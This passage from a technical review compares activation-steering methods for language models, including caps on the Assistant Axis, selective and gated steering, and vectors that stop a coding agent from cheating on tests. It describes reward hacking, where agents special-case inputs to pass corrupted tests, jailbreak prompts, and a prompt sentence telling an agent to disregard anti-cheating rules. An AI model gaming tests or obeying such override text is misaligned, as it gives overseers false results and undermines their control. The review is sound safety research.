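To compare capping with fixed addition, the researchers would need to find the strength of fixed addition that also reduces Qwen's harmful replies from 83% to 41%, then run the same benchmarks. Searching over layers for both methods would be fairest, since fixed addition used one middle layer while capping's layers were chosen through a long search. Without such a test, capping's good benchmark scores could come from its selectivity, its later layers, or the Assistant Axis being a fairly harmless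 direction to steer along.

In the appendices, Lu and colleagues repeated the search for the best cap settings using the first principal component of the role vectors instead of the Assistant Axis. The best settings used slightly earlier layers in Qwen and mostly earlier ones in Llama, and Qwen needed a stricter threshold. In both models, capping along this component reduced harmful replies less than capping along the Assistant Axis did.

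Fixed addition along the two directions, by contrast, had similar effects on jailbreaks, so a cap may depend more than addition on having the right direction. With addition, a developer can compensate for a poor direction by steering more strongly, while a cap stops at the threshold even if the persona hasn't recovered. The evidence is weak, though, because the two kinds of experiment steered different layers.

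### Requested villains and gradual drift

Every jailbreak used to choose the cap includes an instruction to be someone harmful, which is present from the start and stays in the conversation. The cap succeeds if the model stops helping with a harmful request. Gradual drift has a different cause and often a different kind of harm. For example, a lonely user might never ask the model to change character, and the worst reply might be a warm promise to be their only friend. A judge designed to detect help with crimes is unsuited to detecting that harm, and the layers and threshold that work best against jailbreaks may not work best against drift.

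Lu and colleagues optimized the cap's settings against jailbreaks, then checked the chosen settings in replayed conversations. That check only partly addresses whether the settings transfer beyond jailbreaks, and there is some reason to worry that they may not. In Ding and colleagues' long coding sessions, fixed addition restored Qwen's projection on the axis but not its usual way of answering. A cap along the same axis might do better, since it acts at several later layers.

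Capping also shouldn't be expected to correct the assistant's own beliefs. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents describing worlds in which people have different motives for using AI, with about 11 million words for each world. This changed the models' beliefs about their users, which affected how much they trusted and cooperated with others. Capping along the Assistant Axis left the learned beliefs in place. This fits the idea that the axis separates the assistant from other characters, so that if training has changed the assistant, holding the model to that character will preserve the change.

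The capping results also come only from Qwen and Llama, dense models that use all of their parameters for every token. Lu and colleagues did not test any frontier model or any mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks depends on the activation, so even a small edit to the activation could send a token through different ones.

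Reasoning models raise a separate problem because they write out their working before they reply. Lu and colleagues switched this off in Qwen and recommend that others using their code do the same. A threshold calibrated on finished replies may be wrong for the working, where a model tries out and disputes ideas without addressing the user. Capping the working could disturb the reasoning, but capping only the reply would leave the model able to plan in another character.

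## Direct comparisons of addition and capping

Lu and colleagues compared their cap only with an unsteered model, so a well-chosen fixed vector might have worked as well. A few studies have compared selective edits with fixed addition in the same model, but most steer honesty, compassion or cheating rather than the assistant persona. Edits that skip tokens whose activations are already on the desired side of a threshold usually damaged ordinary abilities less than a fixed vector along the same direction. In a coding test, however, a fixed vector that researchers had trained for the purpose gave the best result.

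### Three ways of pushing toward honesty

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) made the fullest comparison in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that called for dishonest or dismissive replies, then used steering to restore the good behavior.

To find a direction for each trait, they had the model answer 50 training prompts under both good and bad system prompts and averaged the activations over each reply. They then fitted a logistic regression, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. The steering direction is perpendicular to this boundary, and $m$ is the projection at which the classifier gives both groups equal probability. This direction was close to the one found by subtraction for compassion in both models and honesty in Llama (average cosine similarity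 of at least 0.94), but less so for honesty in Qwen (0.80). The classifier's main benefit is that it supplies a threshold.

Let $p$ be a token's projection, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ the average projections of good and bad replies, $\sigma^+$ the standard deviation of projections among good replies, and $\alpha$ the strength.

| Method | New projection | Tokens edited |
|---|---|---|
| Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) | $p + \alpha(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$ | all |
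| Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) | $\mu^+ + \alpha\sigma^+$ | those with $p < m$ |
| Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) | $p + 2\alpha(m - p)$ | those with $p < m$ |

SwFC is fixed addition, measured in units of the gap between bad and good replies. StTP moves every low token to a single target. StMP at $\alpha = 1$ moves a token below the boundary to the same distance above it.

Like capping, StTP and StMP leave tokens above the boundary alone, but they push the other tokens well past it. StMP would be a plain floor at $\alpha = 0.5$, but the study tried only strengths from 1 to 4. The study therefore tests selective steering in general and doesn't include a cap like the one on the Assistant Axis.

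Some invented numbers show how far apart the methods are. Suppose bad replies average 4, good replies average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the boundary is at 7. At the strengths that Herbster and colleagues chose for honesty in Llama (4 for SwFC, 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP), three tokens would move like this:

| Starting projection | After SwFC | After StTP | After StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
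| 4 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 6.9 | 30.9 | 28 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 34 | 10 | 10 |

A target 36 standard deviations above the average is less extreme than it sounds, because $\sigma^+$ measures the spread of whole-reply averages, which vary much less than single tokens do. The steering is still strong, which may be why it was enough to steer one of Llama's 80 layers here, while Lu and colleagues had to cap sixteen.

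### What each method restored and what it cost

In the dishonesty test, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a failure from an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asks about the failure. The good and bad prompts differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. In the dismissiveness test, users describe emotional troubles and the bad prompt tells the model to be dismissive.

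A judge model (gpt-oss-120b) scored the replies from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and separately for coherence. For each method, the researchers picked the layer and strength with the highest trait score, provided that coherence stayed at 90% or more of its normal level. The test used 112 prompts for honesty and 40 for compassion:

| Model and trait | Good prompt | Bad prompt | Bad prompt + SwFC | Bad prompt + StTP | Bad prompt + StMP |
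|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Llama, compassion | 81 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |

No method was best in every comparison. In Qwen, fixed addition restored the most honesty, by 14 points, but the least compassion. The steered scores are uncertain by about 3 points for honesty and 1 point for compassion. The researchers appear to have chosen the settings on the same prompts that they report, which would inflate the scores of all three methods.

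The honesty directions also raised scores on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Llama's score went from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, and Qwen's from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. The choice of method made little difference to these scores.

The methods differed more in what they did to ordinary abilities. Herbster and colleagues used MMLU, MT-Bench (80 conversational questions that a judge model scores from 1 to 10) and AlpacaEval, where a judge chooses between the steered and unsteered model's answers to open-ended requests. A win rate of 50% on AlpacaEval means no loss. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, which was 82.2% without steering, changed as follows:

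| Steering toward | SwFC | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Compassion | about 75% | 78.3% | 82.1% |

Results on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval were similar. StMP stayed close to the unsteered model for both traits, StTP did so only for compassion, and SwFC scored lower for both. At higher strengths, SwFC's MMLU accuracy under compassion steering fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

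StMP looks best here, but its honesty gain in Llama was 13 points smaller than SwFC's. A weaker fixed vector might also have preserved more of the model's ability.

A further test, on toxicity, is a fairer comparison. The system prompt told the model to insult people, and the judge scored how non-toxic the replies to 42 new prompts were. Llama scored 19.6 with this system prompt and 89.2 with a good one. Steering raised the lower score to 85.0 with SwFC, 83.1 with StTP and 79.0 with StMP. At the strength that gave 85.0, SwFC won only 6% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the unsteered model, while StTP and StMP won between 44% and 53% at every strength.

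This is the study's best evidence for selective steering, since the methods had similar benefits but did very different amounts of damage. Its one flaw is that the researchers measured toxicity with steering at layer 26 and AlpacaEval with steering at layer 29, and fixed addition may do more damage at the later layer. In the compassion test, coherence under strong fixed addition fell sharply beyond layer 30. But the choice of layer would have to have a very large effect to explain the difference in damage.

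Llama took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without steering, so the tiny amount of extra computation made no measurable difference to speed.

### When a selective edit hits the wrong tokens

StTP did worse than fixed addition (SwFC) in one case. Steering Llama toward honesty with StTP lowered its MMLU score by about 16 points, compared with about 13 for SwFC, for almost the same gain in honesty.

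This is because the classifier learned to separate honest from dishonest replies, and a multiple-choice question about chemistry is neither. In Llama, many tokens from MMLU and AlpacaEval prompts had projections near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP treated them as dishonest and moved them all the way to its distant target.

StMP used the same boundary and lost only about 3 points, because its push shrinks to zero as a token approaches the boundary. In the invented example, a token at 6.9 moves by 0.8 under StMP and by 21.1 under StTP. A gate that switches on a large push at the threshold is risky unless the threshold is in exactly the right place.

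Steering Qwen toward honesty with StTP lowered its MMLU score by only about 0.6 points, so the formula itself did not cause the problem. Yoo and colleagues found a similar mismatch on the Assistant Axis, where ordinary replies in other languages fall below a threshold calibrated on English.

### Repetition in self-play

To test longer conversations, Herbster and colleagues had two copies of the same model talk to each other. One played the assistant, with the bad system prompt and the steering, and the other played the user, without steering. The honesty test had 20 five-turn scenarios. In each turn, the user asked about another concealed part of a failure, such as leaking a company's access key. The compassion test had 40 ten-turn conversations with a distressed user.

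All three methods maintained honesty and compassion through the last turn, but they differed in how much the assistant repeated itself. The researchers counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and four-word sequences repeated from earlier turns. Both counts rise in any conversation because each turn adds more text to match. In Llama, both were highest under SwFC, lower under StTP and lowest under StMP. Llama's counts under StMP in the honesty test stayed close to those of an unsteered model with an honest prompt.

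Fixed addition also made Llama repeat itself within a single reply. In the compassion conversations, the share of repeated four-word sequences rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. Repetition rose less with StTP and stayed level with StMP.

A plausible explanation is that a fixed vector keeps pushing toward the same sympathetic phrases, however sympathetic the reply already is, and those phrases are then part of the model's input in later turns. This failure was hard to predict from single replies, on which SwFC had the highest compassion score of the three methods in Llama, though also the lowest coherence. A developer who tuned a fixed vector only on single replies could easily choose a strength that fails after several turns.

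### Stopping a coding agent from cheating

Meek and colleagues compared addition, ceilings and floors in a more realistic task, in which an agent, Qwen3.5-27B, had to write code that passed a set of tests. Some problems had corrupted tests that contradicted themselves, so the agent could pass only by cheating, for example by detecting a particular input and returning the expected answer. The researchers also ran the original, solvable problems to check whether steering made the agent worse at coding. A run could last up to 120 turns.

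They steered every reasoning token at layer 35, using three kinds of vector:

- The subtraction vector is the difference between reasoning that plans a cheat and reasoning that declines to cheat.
- The specification vector points toward reasoning that cites a written list of rules against cheating.
- The trained vector comes from optimization on 108 examples in which the agent had committed to a cheat. Training made those sentences less likely and made statements like "I should not hack the tests" more likely.

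One study trained a vector using addition and a separate vector using a ceiling. For comparison, it put the written rules in the prompt of an unsteered agent.

Each result comes from 30 problems run twice, or 60 runs. The brackets give 90% confidence intervals, and the table shows a selection of the strengths:

| Method | Cheated on impossible problems | Solved original problems |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% (18–37) | 75% (65–83) |
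| Written rules in the prompt | 2% (0–7) | 77% (67–84) |
| Subtraction vector, ceiling at −8 | 3% (1–10) | 77% (67–84) |
| Subtraction vector, ceiling at −12 | 0% (0–4) | 72% (61–80) |
| Subtraction vector, adding −6 | 0% (0–4) | 77% (67–84) |
| Trained vector, ceiling at −8 | 2% (0–7) | 63% (53–73) |
| Trained vector, adding 16 | 0% (0–4) | 82% (72–88) |
| Specification vector, floor at 16.5 | 10% (5–18) | 73% (63–82) |
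| Specification vector, adding 8 | 3% (1–10) | 72% (61–80) |

Most methods reduce cheating, but the differences in solved problems are mostly too small to interpret. With the trained vector, the model solved 82% of 60 runs, four more than the baseline, and the intervals overlap heavily. The intervals should also be somewhat wider, because two runs of the same problem are not independent.

With the subtraction vector, ceilings and addition performed similarly. Averaged over all the strengths tested, the agent solved 75% of the original problems with ceilings and 72% with addition. With the trained vectors, the averages were 66% with ceilings and 77% with addition, so ceilings seem to have reduced performance more, even though they edit activations selectively. But each method used a different trained vector, and training with a ceiling may have produced a worse one.

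The floors were weak partly because of where the researchers set them. The cheating rate fell from 22% with a floor of 5 to 20% with a floor of 10 and 10% with a floor of 16.5, so a higher floor might have worked better.

The written rules did about as well as the best steering, with almost no drawbacks. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile. They found that adding one sentence, which told the agent to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests, undid most of the rules' benefit. But they didn't run the steered agents with that sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that steering is more robust.

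### From code to advice and fiction

Meek and colleagues then tried their vectors on 400 natural-language tasks that invite a model to game the way its answer will be graded. They used 91 of the tasks to choose new strengths and the other 309 for testing. They also retrained the optimized vectors with simpler target sentences, since these tasks involve no code to submit. A judge model counted cheating and degenerate answers:

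| Method | Cheated | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42% | 4% |
| Retrained vector, ceiling at −25 | 18% | 8% |
| Retrained vector, adding 24 | 12% | 6% |
| Retrained vector, adding 28 | 6% | 11% |
| Subtraction vector, adding −24 | 28% | 1% |
| Specification vector, floor at 40 | 30% | 7% |
| Specification vector, adding 24 | 27% | 3% |

The 90% intervals extend at most five points on either side of these figures. Adding the retrained vector at 24 beat the ceiling at −25 on both measures, although the difference in degenerate answers could be chance. The directions therefore carried over to a new kind of task, but the strengths did not, since the subtraction vector had needed an addition of only −2 to −8 on code.

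In another test, closer to role-play, the model wrote short stories in which characters must answer a question when an honest answer would hurt their interests. For instance, one character has to tell a returns agent whether a stereo was broken before he mailed it. In 120 stories per setting, the character lied 33% of the time without steering, 56% when the researchers added 16 times the subtraction vector, and 27% when they subtracted the same amount.

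Subtracting the vector had a fairly small effect, and in one of the six stories the character lied more often, in 18 of 20 versions compared with 14 without steering. Still, a vector meant to keep a coding agent honest can evidently change what fictional characters do, at least when it is applied in the wrong direction. Capping might change less of the story, but the researchers tested only addition here.

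### Why capping doesn't simply win

The vector can matter more than the rule for applying it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* constructs a vector to add by keeping only the directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. Adding this vector beat six other steering methods, including one that rotates activations, in all 12 combinations of model and task.

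In the same study, cleaning also made vectors less sensitive to unbalanced examples. When the researchers drew about 90% of the examples from one topic, the score of an uncleaned vector fell by 46%, while that of the cleaned one fell by 12%. The comparison didn't include caps or floors, but a developer could cap along a cleaned direction too. Capping along a direction that contains an unwanted topic or tone will push some tokens toward that topic or tone as well.

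Steering an agent away from cheating with Meek and colleagues' subtraction vector also pushes it toward finishing, because an agent that declines to cheat usually submits its work straight away. Addition and a ceiling both have this side effect.

Each form also needs its own tuning, and their strengths are measured in different units. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares several methods by the angle through which they turn an activation, but two edits with the same angle can still affect behavior differently. Matching methods by their effect on behavior is fairer, but researchers must repeat the matching for each model and behavior, since the safe strengths in *How Far Can You Steer?* varied with both.

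Herbster and colleagues may have put fixed addition at a disadvantage by testing SwFC only at strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Even the weakest setting moved every token by the whole distance between an average bad reply and an average good one. They describe SwFC as brittle and say its performance falls sharply after small changes in strength, but some of that may come from the large steps between the strengths they tested.

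A smaller edit doesn't guarantee a smaller change in behavior, or a better one. Ceilings with the subtraction vector left some of the agent's tokens unchanged, but the agent solved about as many problems as with addition. A small edit may also fail to make the intended change, as when capping didn't change the learned beliefs in *Social Priors*.

### How much of this applies to the assistant persona

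Restoring one part of the assistant's character, such as honesty or compassion, may not restore the rest. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions as well. Steering this model toward honesty with StTP raised its MASK honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4%, above the 56.3% that Llama scored before the fine-tuning. But its rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to 24.2%, which is still much worse than the original Llama's.

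In Herbster and colleagues' main experiments, as in Lu and colleagues' jailbreak tests, a hostile system prompt causes the bad behavior, and much of the steering seems to work by weakening that prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens of Llama's reply, honesty reached 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 when they steered the prompt as well. This kind of steering may have less to undo in a conversation that drifts without a hostile instruction. The emotional conversations are closer to the therapy-like talk in which Lu and colleagues saw drift, so the repetition under fixed addition is probably the most relevant warning.

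The poor result for floors in the coding test, however, is weak evidence about the floor on the Assistant Axis. Meek and colleagues' floor pushed every token toward talk of the written rules, which ordinary reasoning rarely mentions. Ordinary assistant replies already have a high projection on the Assistant Axis, so a floor there is much more like the ceiling on cheating, which worked well.

Meek and colleagues found that the highest projection in the tokens before a cheat predicted the cheat better than the average did, so it made sense to cap the peaks. It isn't clear whether persona drift also comes in short spikes. If drift instead lowers the projection of nearly every token, a cap at the assistant's usual level would edit nearly every token and behave much more like fixed addition.

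In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) tried both addition and capping on the Assistant Axis. They had fine-tuned the chatbot OLMo-3-7B on advice from Reddit, which made its replies more varied but also more cynical. On a scale from 1 to 7, a judge model rated the fine-tuned version's advice 2.98 for quality, compared with 4.40 for the original chatbot's. About 4% of the fine-tuned version's replies were contemptuous.

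Capping made almost no difference. The researchers tried floors at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the original chatbot's projections, over a narrow and a wide range of layers. Contempt stayed at 4% to 5% and quality at 2.92 to 2.99. Adding the axis at a fixed strength reduced contempt to about 1%, but quality was still only 2.92.

The experiment was exploratory, and Kumar and colleagues didn't check whether the caps held the projection at the threshold. The fine-tuning had moved the model's replies only about half a standard deviation along the axis, so a cap had little to correct. The added vector may have reduced contempt by pushing the model further toward the assistant end than it had been before the fine-tuning.

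## Experiments with steering that switches on when needed

A cap at the assistant's usual level probably edits about half of all ordinary tokens. A gate can leave nearly all of them unedited, because it allows an edit only when a separate test detects a problem. In experiments, gates have kept much of the benefit of constant steering while doing less damage. But those experiments targeted refusal, toxicity and emotion, and the unwanted behavior was common in the test data. Persona drift may be rare, in which case most of a gate's detections will be false positives.

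### Choosing a signal, a threshold and a strength

The developer first chooses a signal to control the steering. Capping uses the same projection that it changes, but other methods can use a different signal. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, had a second language model score how far each reply had moved from a target value. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, prompted the steered model before each reply to choose how much to adjust each of five personality dimensions. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, steered a smart assistant using simple feedback from its user.

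An outside judge requires an extra model call, but a model that has drifted may be poor at judging its own drift. The signal that switches steering on also has to track the model's replies. The projection onto the Assistant Axis may not always do this, since Ding and colleagues restored the projection in Qwen without restoring the model's usual answers.

The threshold sets the balance between missed drift and false alarms. The developer also has to decide how often to check. Lu and colleagues found three common sources of drift in their case studies: a single jailbreak prompt, a user who slowly escalates, and a conversation whose subject causes drift without anyone intending it. One check at the start could catch the first but would probably miss the other two. Checking every turn covers all three, and checking every token also allows a correction partway through a reply.

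Finally, the developer chooses how hard to push and when to stop. Liscio and colleagues tested a soft gate that multiplies the strength by

$$\sigma(-p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{p}}$$

where $p$ is the projection onto the steering vector. The push is nearly at full strength when $p$ is very negative, at half strength when $p$ is zero, and close to nothing when $p$ is large. It never quite reaches zero, so even well-aligned activations change slightly. Feng and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any predicted adjustment of 0.5 or less, on a scale from −2 to 2.

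A gate can also turn steering off when a prompt is unfamiliar. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compares each prompt's activation with those of a reference set. Steering weakens once a prompt is more unusual than a chosen percentile of that set, and stops when the prompt is more unusual than every example in it. This caution is sensible because nobody knows what the vector does in such cases. But a conversation that has drifted far from the assistant persona may also be unusual by this measure, and the gate would then turn steering off when it was most needed.

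### Conditional Activation Steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the version of this idea that later work builds on. They wanted a model to refuse harmful requests, but adding a refusal vector at every token made it refuse almost anything, including a request to name two countries that use the euro. Their method, known as CAST, uses two vectors. A condition vector $c$ determines when to steer, and a behavior vector $v$ determines what the steering does:

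$$h \leftarrow h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity. The function $f$ is 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise.

The similarity between an activation $h$ and its projection onto the condition vector $c$ equals the absolute value of the cosine similarity between $h$ and $c$. It therefore measures how closely the two line up, but not whether they point in the same or opposite directions. Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function to the projection, which doesn't restore the sign. A gate for the assistant persona would need to keep the sign, because the two ends of the Assistant Axis mean opposite things.

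To find the refusal vector, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusing or complying replies. They derived the harmful condition from 4,050 machine-written prompts in 45 categories, each paired with a random harmless instruction. They then searched for the best layer, the best threshold, and whether steering should turn on above or below it. They chose the combination with the highest F1 score, which balances the share of flagged prompts that are harmful against the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the best combination checked layer 7 and turned steering on when the similarity was below 0.048.

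They tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. For three of them, the refusal rates before and after conditional steering were:

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

This is a strong result, but refusal is unusually well suited to a gate because a harmful request is usually visible in the prompt, so the software can decide whether to steer before the model writes anything. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses CAST as a baseline and, like the original code, runs CAST's check only while the model processes the prompt. Holding a persona would require at least a new check at every turn.

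Lee and colleagues also reversed the condition, so that the model refused everything except one permitted subject. This worked better when the permitted subject was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, because hate speech is further in meaning from the other categories. A developer might want to steer whenever a conversation doesn't look like ordinary assistant work. That would probably be harder, because ordinary assistant work covers nearly every subject.

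### A finer gate for each entry of the activation

When CAST turns on, it adds the whole vector. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, September 2026) also selects which of the activation's thousands of entries to change.

An entry has to pass two tests. The researchers run the first test once, in advance, to check whether the entry distinguishes wanted from unwanted text. They estimate the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value in that entry than a random wanted one, so 0.5 means that the entry carries no information. With 700 examples of each kind, an entry passes only if this probability is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

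The second test runs at every token. The researchers fit one normal curve to the entry's values in wanted text and another to its values in unwanted text. They steer the entry only if its current value is more probable under the unwanted curve. The full edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

where $g$ is the existing gate, the two $m$ vectors contain a 1 for each entry that passes a test and a 0 for each that fails, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

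Fereidouni and colleagues added these tests to CAST and to DSAS, which scales the push by a classifier's output. They compared the methods at a limited cost. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could rise by at most 5%, and the probability of the correct answer on MMLU could fall by at most 3%. The lowest share of toxic continuations within those limits was:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
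|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

The second test, which checks whether an entry is currently expressing the unwanted behavior, seems to matter more than the first, which checks whether it ever can. In Gemma with DSAS, the second test alone reduced toxicity to 1.26%, compared with 2.06% for the first.

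Applied to the Assistant Axis, this kind of selection would change the direction of the push, so the activation would no longer move straight along the axis. If the selected entries account for half of the vector's squared length, the activation's projection onto the axis moves only half as far as with the whole vector. A developer could compensate by pushing harder, but that would also move the activation further in other directions.

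### Comparing gates at the same budget

A gate that steers more tokens usually has a larger effect, which makes gates hard to compare. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues solved this problem in *Right Token, Right Time* by giving every gate the same intervention budget. With a 20% budget, each gate may steer about one token in five. The vector, its strength and the layer are also the same, so any difference in effect comes from which tokens the gate selects.

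The vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, most of which are inactive at any one token. The researchers added up the directions of the ten features whose activity was most elevated in text with the target behavior.

Their simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers the tokens least aligned with the desired behavior. It turns on when a token's projection is below a threshold, which the researchers set so that the gate uses up the steering budget. CFP keeps no record of earlier projections, so it treats a single token with a low projection the same as the tenth in a row.

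Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds a short memory. Let $z_t$ be the projection of token $t$ toward the desired behavior, measured in standard deviations from its typical value, and let $z^*$ be the target. CLABS computes the current shortfall, updates a running average of shortfalls, and turns both into a probability of steering:

$$e_t = z^* - z_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t$$

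$$P_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(P_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t;\; 0,\, 1\big)$$

The software then steers the token with probability $P_t$. The clip keeps the probability between 0 and 1, and $P_0$ adjusts the overall rate to the budget. Engineers call this a proportional-integral controller because it responds to both the current and accumulated error.

In the experiments, $z^*$ was 0.75, $\kappa_p$ was 1, and both $\kappa_i$ and $\beta$ were 0.2. When a token is half a standard deviation short, these settings add 0.52 to the probability of steering if the shortfall is new and 0.60 if it has lasted for many tokens. The memory therefore makes a fairly small difference, and it covers only about the last five tokens.

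### When the feedback stays stable

Steering creates a feedback loop because it changes the text, which changes the next projections and therefore the next steering decision. If each correction is too large, the loop could become unstable, with the model swinging back and forth around the target.

Eshraghi and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which part of each token's alignment carries over to the next token and each push adds a fixed amount. They proved that the average error settles under two conditions. The correction for the current shortfall must be no larger than the carryover, so it can't overshoot and reverse the error. The correction for the accumulated shortfall must also stay below a limit, which is higher when the memory is longer. Even then, the running average reduces a steady shortfall without removing it, because old errors fade from the average.

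The proof applies only while the probability of steering is strictly between 0 and 1. With the settings in the experiments, a change of about one standard deviation in the projection takes the probability from 0 to 1. If projections are roughly normal with their usual spread, fewer than 40% of tokens can fall inside a range that narrow. For most tokens, the gate would then act as an ordinary on-off switch, and the proof would not apply.

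The assumption that every push adds the same amount is also rough. When a single layer is steered, a push can affect the next measurement at that layer only by changing the text, and many pushes won't change the next word.

### What the budgeted gates achieved

Eshraghi and colleagues tested two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the models to continue toxic prompts less toxically and neutral prompts with fear or sadness. For comparison, they tested gates that chose tokens at random and gates that chose either tokens where the model was uncertain about the next word or tokens that the autoencoder represented accurately.

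CFP and CLABS changed behavior most at every matched budget. At the smallest budgets, they had two to three times the effect of the random and uncertainty gates. Steering about half the tokens with CLABS had 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token toward fear or sadness.

Another test measured how much each part of CLABS reduced toxicity in Gemma at a budget of 50%. Random steering reduced the toxicity score by 0.12. Using only the running average reduced it by 0.15, using only the current shortfall by 0.21, and using both by 0.24. Results varied by about 0.02 or 0.03 between runs, so using the current shortfall clearly helps, but the extra gain from adding the running average could be partly chance.

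To check the cost, the researchers steered the models while they answered 200 ordinary instructions. Two judge models compared each answer with the unsteered model's answer. In the table, each pair of win rates comes from GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 50% means that steering made no difference to quality. The model is Gemma, and the three gates steer about half the tokens:

| Method | Less toxicity: win rates | Perplexity | More fear: win rates | Perplexity |
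|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 23.0 | – | 23.0 |
| Written instruction | 42%, 46% | 23.5 | 50%, 48% | 24.1 |
| Every token | 43%, 45% | 41.2 | 38%, 40% | 48.6 |
| Random gate | 50%, 52% | 30.2 | 41%, 45% | 33.1 |
| CFP | 57%, 56% | 24.5 | 47%, 47% | 27.1 |
| CLABS | 56%, 56% | 23.9 | 45%, 46% | 25.4 |

Steering every token badly damaged fluency. Steering a random half of the tokens avoided only some of that damage, while CFP and CLABS avoided most of it. CLABS was slightly more fluent and CFP had slightly higher win rates, but the gaps in win rate are within the uncertainty of about 2.5 points. Llama showed the same pattern when the researchers reduced its toxicity.

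Surprisingly, steering against toxicity improved the answers. These were base models, so their unsteered answers were probably weak and easy to improve. A model already trained as a chatbot might not improve at all.

These results support steering only the tokens that need it, an effect that earlier comparisons between caps and fixed vectors couldn't isolate. They are much weaker evidence that such steering can hold an assistant persona through a conversation, because the models had no post-trained assistant persona and the memory started from zero with each new piece of text.

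A developer could apply the same formula to whole replies instead of tokens. But if the projection suddenly dropped by 5 and stayed there, a running average with $\beta = 0.2$ would show a shortfall of only 1 after one reply and about 2.4 after three. The average would recover just as slowly when the user returned to ordinary questions, so steering could continue after it was no longer needed. Since a model's position seems to depend mostly on the latest message, averaging over many replies would probably be more useful against slow escalation than against sudden drift.

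### Most alarms are false when drift is rare

Suppose a gate checks 10,000 turns, of which 200 (2%) have drifted. If it switches steering on in 90% of the drifted turns and 5% of the 9,800 ordinary ones, it steers 180 drifted turns and 490 ordinary ones. So about 73% of the turns it steers needed no correction.

A balanced sample would hide this problem. With 200 drifted and 200 ordinary turns, the same gate would raise 180 correct alarms and only 10 false ones. CAST's test was close to balanced, with 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. A developer can make a similar mistake by copying an equal budget into a product. If 2% of turns have drifted and a gate steers 20% of turns, at least 90% of the steered turns are ordinary.

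The harm from a false alarm depends on the edit. As in the earlier arithmetic, let ordinary turns have an average projection of 10 and drifted turns an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 2. A gate that turns on below 6.7 has roughly the detection and false-alarm rates above. The developer can then apply a full-strength push of 4.65 or raise the projection only as far as a floor of 8.65:

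| Method | Ordinary turns edited | Average move when edited | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push without a gate | 9,800 | 4.65 | 45,570 |
| Floor without a gate | 2,450 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |
| Gate and full-strength push | 490 | 4.65 | about 2,280 |
| Gate on the projection, then floor | 490 | 2.8 | about 1,360 |
| Gate on an unrelated signal, then floor | about 120 | 1.2 | about 150 |

The ungated floor causes only slightly more total movement than the gated push, but it makes small changes to many turns, while the gated push makes large changes to a few.

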